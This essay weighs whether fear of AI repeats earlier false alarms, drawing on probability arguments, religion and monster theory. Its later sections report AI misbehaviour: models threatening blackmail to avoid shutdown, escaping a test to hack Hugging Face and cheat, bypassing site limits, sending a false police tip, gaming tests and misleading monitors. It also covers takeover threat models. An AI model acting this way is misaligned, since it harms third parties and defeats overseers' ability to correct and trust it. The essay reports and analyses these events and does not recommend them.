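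After twenty false alarms in a row, the rule gives a chance of 1/22, or about 4.5%. This is much less reassuring than the sceptics suggest, and close to the 5% that the median AI researcher gave for extinction or permanent disempowerment in the survey by Grace and colleagues. Even a hundred false alarms would leave a chance of about 1%.

The result also depends on which precedents one counts. *Facing ai extinction* (2023) compares AI to humans, whose cognitive abilities let them outcompete other species for resources and drive many to extinction. One could also count rivals whose superiority somebody had measured, such as the power loom, the tractor, and the programs that beat the best players at chess and Go. Weavers and horses lost most of their work to such rivals, while professional chess and Go players mostly kept theirs.

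| Cases | What counts as the fear coming true | Record | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty past alarms | The disaster happens | 0 of 20 | 4.5% |
| A hundred past alarms | The disaster happens | 0 of 100 | 1% |
| Four measured rivals | Those who did the work lose most of it | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Four measured rivals | Those who did the work die out | 0 of 4 | 17% |

The last figure is high only because there are so few cases. With four cases, Laplace's rule can't give a figure below 17%, even if every rival was harmless. The four cases are also hand-picked. Adding the pocket calculator, which was better at arithmetic than any accountant but didn't put accountants out of work, would lower the 50% to 43%.

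The rule also assumes the cases are independent. All nine species of moa died out after people settled in New Zealand. Counting them separately would put the chance of extinction for the next species at 91%, but that counts one human settlement nine times. Mueller's list has the same fault, because its repeated warnings about nuclear war are really one alarm.

AI arguably belongs among the rivals whose abilities have been measured. The chess-playing Turk and Clever Hans failed as soon as someone examined them properly, whereas AI systems have passed much harder tests. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander points out that GPT-3 could not reliably add one trophy to two, that GPT-4 could, and that each generation has been better than the last. He cites research in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' scores on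 a wide range of tests, in response to Pinker's argument that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to humans to machines. Alexander admits that AI is still worse than people at some things, but sees no reason to expect progress to stop just short of the human level.

AI measurably leads humans in parts of mathematics but not yet in everything, and the fear of extinction is mostly about a machine that would surpass us in general, so neither class fits well. It makes more sense to start from the 4.5% and adjust it for evidence about AI itself. If that evidence is five times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, odds of 1 to 21 become 5 to 21, or about 19%. Evidence that is more likely when the danger isn't real would lower the figure.

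Laplace would probably have agreed. He used the rule to calculate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, then said that anyone who understands why it rises can be far more confident than the count alone justifies.

### Survivors and averted dangers

A column in To Vima observes that humanity has "(so far)" survived the atom bomb, genetic engineering and its own pollution. But any such list will include only threats that humanity survived, because an extinction would leave no one to write it.

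Suppose that 1,000 planets each face twenty dangers, one after another, and that each danger has a 10% chance of killing everyone. About 122 planets will still have inhabitants at the end. Historians on those planets will find twenty alarms and no extinction. If they use Laplace's rule, they will estimate that the next danger has a 4.5% chance of being fatal, which is less than half the true figure.

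Past survival is still some evidence about the risk of extinction, even though nobody would be left to study a history that ended in one. Disasters that kill a tenth or a third of humanity leave plenty of people to record them. If our history had been full of dangers that could easily have killed everyone, we should expect to find many disasters of that size, but there are few.

Survival is also stronger evidence about some dangers than others. In 1945 physicists considered whether the first atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk to programmers, says the physicists decided there was a safe margin, and that we know they were right because the audience is there to hear about it. This reasoning works for the atmosphere because the laws of physics were the same at every later test. It would not work for the Cold War, because a world that had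 a one-in-three chance of nuclear war and got lucky looks the same today as a world that was never in danger.

Some alarms also look false because people acted on them. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Luccioni and LaCroix note that the science was still developing, so the treaty came with expert panels that reviewed the evidence and proposed amendments. The ozone layer has begun to recover. Someone who knew only that the predicted disaster never came could easily mistake the ozone warning for a false alarm.

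This is a problem for Mueller, who approvingly quotes a *New York Times* editorial saying that human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If that is why the world avoided nuclear war, the danger was real and the people who warned of it may have helped, so their warnings cannot count as examples of groundless alarm.

People who raise alarms cannot claim every failed prediction as a success, however. To count a danger as averted, they need evidence that somebody acted and that the action worked. Scientists can measure the decline of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer and explain why that helps. The case of the year 2000 computer bug is much less clear. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars beforehand correcting programs that stored years as two digits. Very little went wrong on 1 January, but countries that had done much less to prepare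 also had few problems.

### Where a fear comes from

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a belief true or false by how someone came to hold it. A hypochondriac who worries about cancer because his father died of it may still have cancer, and the way to find out is to examine him.

Arguments about AI often come close to this mistake. Alexander accused Pinker of making or repeating claims that people who fear AI do so because they are male, or can't be trusted because they live unconventional lives. Pinker (2026) replied in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* that attacking an idea is not the same as attacking a person, though he still called most doom scenarios preposterous. Whoever is right about what Pinker said, the private lives of people who fear AI have no bearing on what AI will do.

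Showing that a fear resembles religion doesn't refute it either. SSRC's *the ai apocalypse* sets out the usual parts of an apocalyptic story, such as a prophecy, a period of trials and a moment when humanity's survival is at stake. Warnings about AI often fit this outline, but so would an accurate warning about an approaching asteroid. A fear can also have a psychological cause, such as a threat to people's sense of being unique, and still be correct.

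The origin of a fear matters when the fear is the only evidence. If a faulty smoke detector goes off every evening at six, the noise at six is not evidence for or against a fire, and anyone who smells smoke should still leave. Similarly, a person who would dread AI whether or not it was dangerous adds nothing to the case for worrying, and neither does a poll of a million such people. But to rebut an argument with steps that others can check, such as Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, critics have to find a step that fails.

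Many public warnings are somewhere in between, because an expert gives a figure without showing how they derived it. Prospect is right to complain that journalists hardly asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and assumed that people who make the technology must know best. When an estimate comes without any working, readers have to rely on the expert's word, so it is reasonable to ask about the expert's motives. But the suggestion that alarm is good advertising applies much better to chief executives than to Coxon, who resigned, or to the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google so that he could speak more freely.

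People who play down fears of AI can have motives too. New Humanist notes that Peter Thiel, who warned early on that fear would lead to harmful regulation, has invested in several AI companies. It then rightly considers his warning on its merits anyway.

The estimates differ so much that some people doubt they mean anything. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites a group of nine forecasters who gave a 30.5% chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200. Another group of 89 forecasters and experts gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by the end of this century. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the lower figure is closer to the truth, but concludes from the spread that forecasters are "clueless". Some of the gap exists because the two groups were answering different questions. If Véliz is right about the rest, neither the low estimates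 nor the high ones are a good guide to the risk.

### Whether a small chance is enough

Someone who accepts that the fear of AI is probably mistaken may still want precautions, just as people insure houses that will almost certainly never burn down. Wrongly dismissing the fear of AI would be much worse than wrongly dismissing the fear of comics.

Sceptics reply that this reasoning would justify acting on every alarm if the disaster were bad enough. That depends on which victims are counted, and it is not true if only the people alive today count. There are about 8 billion of them. Suppose a safety measure reduces the chance of extinction by a tenth. If the original chance was 1%, the measure saves 8 million lives on average. If it was one in a billion, the measure saves less than one life on average, and almost any cost would be too high.

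The sceptics' objection is much stronger if one also counts people who might live in the future. If there were ten quadrillion of them, the same measure against the one-in-a-billion danger would save a million lives on average. Even a far-fetched alarm then seems to justify action, and nobody can reliably tell a one-in-a-billion danger from a one-in-a-trillion one. Different alarms can also justify opposite precautions, such as slowing down AI development for fear of AI itself, or speeding it up for fear that a hostile country will build it first.

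An easy way to tell false alarms from real ones is to investigate them before doing anything drastic. Before the 1945 bomb test, Enrico Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, but The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* points out that Hans Bethe had already calculated that this was almost certainly impossible. A later fear, that tiny machines called "grey goo" would consume all life on Earth as they copied themselves, came from a short thought experiment in a 1986 book by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler. According to TechCentral.ie, Britain's Royal Society looked into it and found the possibility too remote for regulators to worry about.

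Investigation has not settled whether the danger from AI is real. Idle Words explains that the bomb physicists could trust their result because the laws governing nuclear reactions were fairly simple and well understood. Nobody has comparable laws for predicting what a machine cleverer than its makers would do, so people have to choose precautions without a calculation like Bethe's.

Those precautions have drawbacks. New Humanist warns that frightened democracies adopt emergency powers and may keep them after the fear has faded. It argues that laws on AI should be limited and easy to reverse, and notes that the European Union's AI Act requires periodic reviews but has no expiry date that would force lawmakers to reconsider it fully. Delay could also lead to more deaths if AI would have helped to cure diseases. Luccioni and LaCroix add that licences and expensive safety rules may protect the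 largest AI companies, which they are meant to restrain, from smaller competitors.

Waiting for proof is risky as well. Orben considers it extreme to restrict every technology until its makers prove it harmless, but she also cites the sociologist David Collingridge's warning that by the time a technology's harms are obvious, society may depend on it too heavily to control it easily. She suggests making policy early, monitoring the results and correcting mistakes. This approach suits measures such as testing AI models before release, which cost fairly little if the alarm is false. It works less well against extinction, since nobody would be left to correct a policy that had been too weak.

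## Whether the fear of AI continues the old pattern or differs in kind

The more closely AI resembles the things people feared before, the more past false alarms should count against the fear of AI. The table compares AI with four older kinds of rival.

| | Spirits | Animals | Machines before computers | Extraterrestrials | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | No good evidence | Yes, but not the clever rivals of fiction | Yes, but without minds | Unknown | Yes, but not known to be superior in general |
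| Has anyone measured its superiority? | No | In the senses, not in intellect | In strength and speed | No | Yes, in board games and parts of mathematics |
| Who made it? | God, in Christian and Muslim doctrine | God or evolution | People | God or evolution | People, largely out of human writing |
| Can it improve itself? | It gains experience, but its rank is fixed | Only by slow evolution | Only in fiction | Perhaps | It helps with AI research, which people still direct |
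| What would restrain it? | God | Its body and its lack of writing | Its need for people | Distance | Training, testing and the off switch |
| Who raised the alarm? | Theologians and judges | Satirists and novelists | Satirists and novelists | Novelists and some scientists | Developers, other scientists, clergy and politicians |

No single feature separates AI from all the other things people have feared. Animals and power looms also exist, people also built the looms, and Good described a self-improving machine in 1959. The machine people fear most, one that surpasses us in general ability and escapes our control, does not exist yet, as far as anyone outside the AI companies can tell.

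The fear of AI differs most clearly from earlier fears in what restrains the rival. Augustine's demons could act only with God's permission. Giant ants would struggle to breathe, Butler's machines needed people to breed them, and any aliens are probably very far away. Nobody had to maintain these restraints. With AI, developers have to build the restraints and keep improving them as the systems become more capable.

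Isaac Asimov anticipated this in his story *Runaround* (1942), in which robots must not harm people, must obey orders and must protect themselves, in that order of importance. Two men on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium they need to survive from a pool, but it keeps circling the pool, caught between its order and an unusually strong drive to protect itself. Nautilus' *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026) points out that many of Asimov's stories are about how hard it is to apply the laws without disaster.

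### Geraci's Apocalyptic AI

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has made the best-known case that ideas about AI come from the Bible and related texts. He calls the movement he studies Apocalyptic AI. Its main writers were the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to match human intelligence and then quickly surpass it, so that people could keep up only by merging with the machines. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) summarises his argument that this story borrows its structure from works such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation.

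| Jewish and Christian apocalypse | Moravec and Kurzweil's version |
|---|---|
| Good and evil divide the world | Mind and body, or software and hardware, divide the world |
| Believers feel out of place in a corrupt world | People feel let down by biological minds, which learn slowly and die |
| God creates a glorious new world | Machine intelligence spreads across the universe in what Moravec calls a "Mind Fire" |
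| The saved receive immortal bodies | People upload their minds into machines |
| Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the old world ends | Technology creates a paradise on Earth before biological life gives way |

The last row is the best evidence of borrowing. Anyone might dream of living forever, but two groups are unlikely to come up with a two-stage paradise independently.

Moravec and Kurzweil looked forward to all this, however, so the thesis explains hope for AI much better than fear of it. Someone who thinks minds are entirely physical, accepts that they will die and expects no paradise can still worry about a machine that outwits its owners. Beth Singler, whose essay Geraci and Robinson introduce, argues that anxiety underlies both the hope and the despair. If so, the fear of AI may have the same cause as apocalyptic religion even where it doesn't follow the same story.

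Ruby Thelot's essay for SSRC applies a similar outline to the fear of AI. In Thelot's reading, our flawed bodies are the fallen world, mass unemployment is the time of trials, and the researcher who works out how to control superintelligence is the saviour. Thelot mentions a list of more than 200 public predictions that the world would soon end, and concludes that warnings about AI matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

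Thelot describes the cataclysm in both stories as inevitable, but some warnings about AI don't treat disaster that way. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and hopes they will do better. The last of his three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026 was about safety standards and international coordination.

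Biblical prophets made conditional threats too. In the Book of Jonah, God spares Nineveh because its people repent. But nobody in Nineveh could have checked Jonah's reasons for the warning.

### Monster theory

A broader version of the continuity claim comes from monster theory, which treats monsters as products of the societies that imagine them. The literary scholar Jeffrey Jerome Cohen set out the theory in seven theses in 1996. In *Between Fear and Desire, the "Monster" Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Ahmed Tlili (2025) rewords these theses and applies them to AI.

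1. A monster embodies its culture. AI embodies worries about jobs and privacy, and also hopes for better medicine.
2. A monster always escapes. AI outgrows every definition, crosses borders and surprises its makers.
3. A monster upsets categories. If a program paints a picture, it is unclear who the artist is.
4. A monster stands for what is different. Chatbots that imitate sympathy make people unsure what is special about human company.
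5. A monster marks a change under way. AI is altering what doctors and teachers do.
6. Fear of the monster is fear of oneself. A biased system repeats the prejudices of the people whose writing trained it, and the fear of a rogue AI reflects our own destructiveness.
7. A monster is a sign of its times. AI reflects present-day inequality and the hope of solving climate change.

Most of this would fit the golem or Wells's Martians just as well. The theory is appealing because it explains why the same themes recur over the centuries without anyone having copied them. The third thesis also resembles the distinctiveness threat that psychologists found in people's reactions to androids.

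The theory fits AI too easily. Tlili counts being hard to define as a way of escaping, so AI would satisfy the second thesis even if no system had ever left the computer it was supposed to stay on. Because the theory fits safe and dangerous AI equally well, it cannot help anyone tell them apart. Tlili applies the theory without dismissing the danger. He warns that AI might overtake humans if people keep feeding it data and neglect their own development.

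### "Scary stories" and the will to survive

The science writer Amanda Gefter makes a more specific case in *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, April 2026). Her main example is a story the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told on television, in which GPT-4 could not solve a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it hired a person online to solve it and lied that it had a vision impairment.

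The transcripts of the experiment are less alarming. According to the essay's reprint in Nautilus, researchers had told the model to hire someone and had given it an account, a false name and a credit card. The model made up the lie about poor eyesight itself, but people with poor eyesight often complain online about these puzzles, so a language model was likely to write it. Gefter concludes that such stories reveal more about us than about the models, and that they work as marketing for AI companies.

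She also asks what a machine would need to care about surviving. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, told her it would need a body, by which he means parts that depend on one another and on the outside world, and that fall apart if the system acts badly. A living cell, for example, has to let in food without dissolving, so some things are good for it and others are bad. A chatbot's existence doesn't depend on what it writes.

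In this view, self-preservation has to be a system's basic goal and cannot arise as a step towards another goal. Geoffrey Hinton argues that it could. Gefter adds that a machine with a real will to live would be a poor servant. The only AI story that would frighten her is one in which a chatbot thinks for a moment and replies "Not today" to a task it has been given.

Di Paolo may well be right about caring, but the danger doesn't require it. A chess program protects its queen because it wins more often with one, not because the rules tell it to or because it has feelings about the queen. Similarly, an AI agent could resist being switched off because it cannot finish its task once it is off.

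Gefter's interviews support this. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who thinks people overestimate AI, told her that a system with access to your bank account could have "catastrophic effects" even if it was only playing a role. Gefter herself sees no reason to fear AI taking over the world "unless, of course, we tell them to". That is a large exception, because more than a billion people can give AI instructions.

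### Models that have read the stories

Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that turn on people. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude models, in an invented office scenario, had threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being shut down. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company now believes the behaviour originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in preserving itself. The company says newer models no longer do this.

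Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, offer a way to picture how this happens. In the 1930s the scholars Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded illiterate singers in Yugoslavia who could perform an epic for hours. The singers put it together afresh each time from stock heroes, fights and phrases instead of memorising it. Farrell and Shalizi think AI models do something similar with a far larger stock, which includes monsters, mathematics and computer code, and that an AI agent can also act out the story in the world.

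In the TechRadar interview *If we don’t like it, we’ll kill it*, Dave Bradley and Kelly Vero, who have written a book about these stories, trace them back to the golden servants of Hephaestus and argue that they have also shaped some of the technology people later built.

Stories about earlier rivals, such as sermons about demons or *The War of the Worlds*, could not influence how those rivals behaved. But if AI models act out what they have read, the old stories are one of the causes of the danger. People who consider the fear of AI an old story usually discount it for that reason, but a model that sabotages its operators does the same harm if it learned to do so from stories.

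This kind of failure may be one of the easier ones to correct, since developers can change what a model learns from. Christiano is more worried about failures that come from training models to earn high scores. He says such models increasingly cheat and lie to score well, and that when developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

### What AI systems have done

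In July 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on the test.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's cases arose from a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left its cybersecurity tests connected to the internet. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, and one of them attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic says these models had received their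 usual safety training, but not the filters and monitoring it adds to released products.

In October Anthropic reported a further set of unintended actions by Claude on real websites, some of which belonged to government agencies. They included exploiting simple software flaws, submitting forms and getting round limits on access to data, according to Shirin Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic describes most of this as persistence, meaning that when Claude could not finish a task as given, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. In one case a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, apparently because it was making up example text for a form.

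None of these cases looks like a revolt. Anthropic's models more or less followed their instructions, but they acted on real targets, and the company judged the effects of the October cases to be minimal. The OpenAI case is more disturbing because the models left the place they were supposed to stay in.

Paul Christiano says the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences, which are big ones, were that the models did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he says such incidents have so far caused "very small-scale harms", but that the harm could become irreversible with much more powerful systems.

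People who feared demons also believed they had seen what demons did, and pointed to sick children, dead cattle and thousands of confessions. But when Salazar checked the Basque confessions, he found nothing to support them. In the case of AI, there are records of what the models did, and people outside the companies have confirmed some of it. The Philadelphia police, for example, published their own account of the false tip and complained that Anthropic had taken two months to notice and report it.

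### The developers' warnings

Unlike the theologians who warned about demons, many of the people warning about AI work for the companies that build what they fear. In late November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their most advanced unreleased models could be made safe enough to release. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* gives two reasons for their concern: training that rewards models for passing tests can teach them to game the tests, and the most advanced models increasingly conceal their reasoning. Some employees think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop.

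Christiano, an OpenAI Foundation board member, said in his first lecture that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. By takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens in the world, and that trying to stop them would be as useless as one person trying to stop the US army. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he has no mathematical model behind this and calls any figure a subjective opinion. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. Many people would call a 15% chance of such a bad outcome a high risk, so it is unclear how much he had changed his mind by November.

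The obvious objection is that some of those raising the alarm profit from it. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that alarm advertises a company's product, and Infobae notes that it can help AI safety organisations raise money, because donors give more when the danger seems urgent. This is a fair reason to discount general statements about how dangerous AI will be.

The possibility that AI companies want free advertising is a much weaker reason to discount the incidents. After Anthropic's October report, the White House said that AI companies would have to notify anyone their models affected, and Anthropic cut off internet access for its internal tests. A company seeking free advertising would be very unlikely to choose a false murder tip. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offer price for the first time on the day Axios published the employees' fears. This proves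 little, because the shares fell before the stock market opened and the article may have had nothing to do with it. But the employees want their own company to stop training models, so it is not obvious that they are trying to promote its products.

A better complaint is that outsiders cannot see most of the evidence. Christiano said that three researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent weeks examining private data at Anthropic and reached a conclusion similar to his about how fast AI research was speeding up. They could not publish the results, so readers have to trust the researchers, much as they would any confidential source.

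### Minds and goals

Another objection is that doing well on tests doesn't amount to having a mind. In *Machine Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence, Super-Intelligence, and Human Dignity*, the theologian Ted Peters (2025) lists seven marks of intelligence. Solving problems is one, and the others include having an inner life, forming intentions and reflecting on oneself. He thinks intelligence requires a self that sets its own goals. He quotes the computer scientist and theologian Noreen Herzfeld, who calls treating AI as a person a category error because a computer has no consciousness, emotions or will.

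If they are right, AI is less like an angel than it seems, and nobody needs to fear that it hates us. But a system without a self can still break into a computer, as the models did this summer. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan monk who advises the Vatican on AI, denies that AI has a mind but still fears it. In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, he calls it a grave error to confuse data processing with wisdom. He also wants nobody to develop superintelligence unless scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public consents. A commenter on the article argues that even if humans have souls and machines don't, we don't know what souls do, so we can't infer from their absence what machines will be unable to do.

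In the 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker argues that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and it doesn't supply the goal. Humans like to dominate their rivals because they are the product of natural selection, which is a competition, but a machine need not be like that. Pinker thinks the mistake comes partly from the idea of a great chain of being, with AI placed above humans as humans are placed above animals. The comparison is slightly unfair, because believers in the chain never expected the angels above them to take their place.

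Hinton starts from the same premise and reaches the opposite conclusion. Myle (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano Converge on Urgent Three-Year Warnings*, summarises Hinton's argument that, because intelligence and goals are separate, a very capable system might not particularly care what people want. Both men are partly right, because the premise means that a clever machine need not be either hostile or kind. Aquinas likewise thought that demons were intelligent but not kind. The disagreement is about which goals training produces, and observing the models is a better way to settle that than thinking about intelligence in general.

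Pinker also argues that nobody clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would put it in charge without testing it, and that without human help an AI would be "an impotent brain in a vat". The events of 2026 have weakened both points. The models got out while people were testing them, and Anthropic's needed only a connection someone had left open by mistake.

His argument about what a takeover would require is stronger. Attacking a website is very different from running power stations and chip factories, and none of the incidents shows how AI could seize these and keep them. Christiano's second lecture suggests several routes, including hacking, political persuasion, robots and new weapons, but these are arguments about the future.

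### Which differences are of degree and which of kind

Several differences between AI and earlier rivals are differences of degree. Machines had outdone people at particular tasks for centuries, and Turing and Good had given warnings from inside the field. AI now surpasses people at more tasks, including much of research mathematics, and more of its developers are worried.

Self-improvement differs only in degree so far, because people still direct the research that AI speeds up. Christiano now puts the chance of a sustained acceleration at about two thirds, up from a half two months earlier, though he has little confidence in the data. If AI systems began to design their successors without people, as Good imagined, self-improvement would differ in kind, because human inventors would no longer set the pace.

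The fear of AI differs in kind from fears of spirits and extraterrestrials because people can examine AI. Augustine's readers could consider his arguments and authority, but they could not test a demon. Someone who doubts a claim about a released AI model can often test the model, and the result may be reassuring.

People also affect the danger in a way that is new in kind. Engineers choose how to train and restrain AI, and even the stories people tell about it may change what it does. Whether the fear of AI comes true therefore depends partly on how people respond to it, which was never the case with the fear of Martians.

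The continuity claim may still be true of many people who fear AI. In YouGov's polls, Americans were about as concerned in spring 2026 that AI would end the human race as they had been three years earlier, despite the progress in between. A fear that changes so little with the evidence probably has other sources, and old stories are a plausible one. The fear inside the AI companies seems different. The commentator Andrew Curran, quoted in IBTimes UK, says people he knew there began to change their minds in June, as models became more persistent and capable in internal tests. This is one man's impression, but it is what one would expect if the employees were reacting to what they saw.

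Being able to examine AI is an advantage only while the examination works. Axios's sources described internal models that gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher said that if models became smarter than us, they would "in fact be able to trick us successfully". Test results would then be much less reliable, and people would have to guess at the aims of something that understood them better than they understood it, much as Augustine thought they had to with demons.
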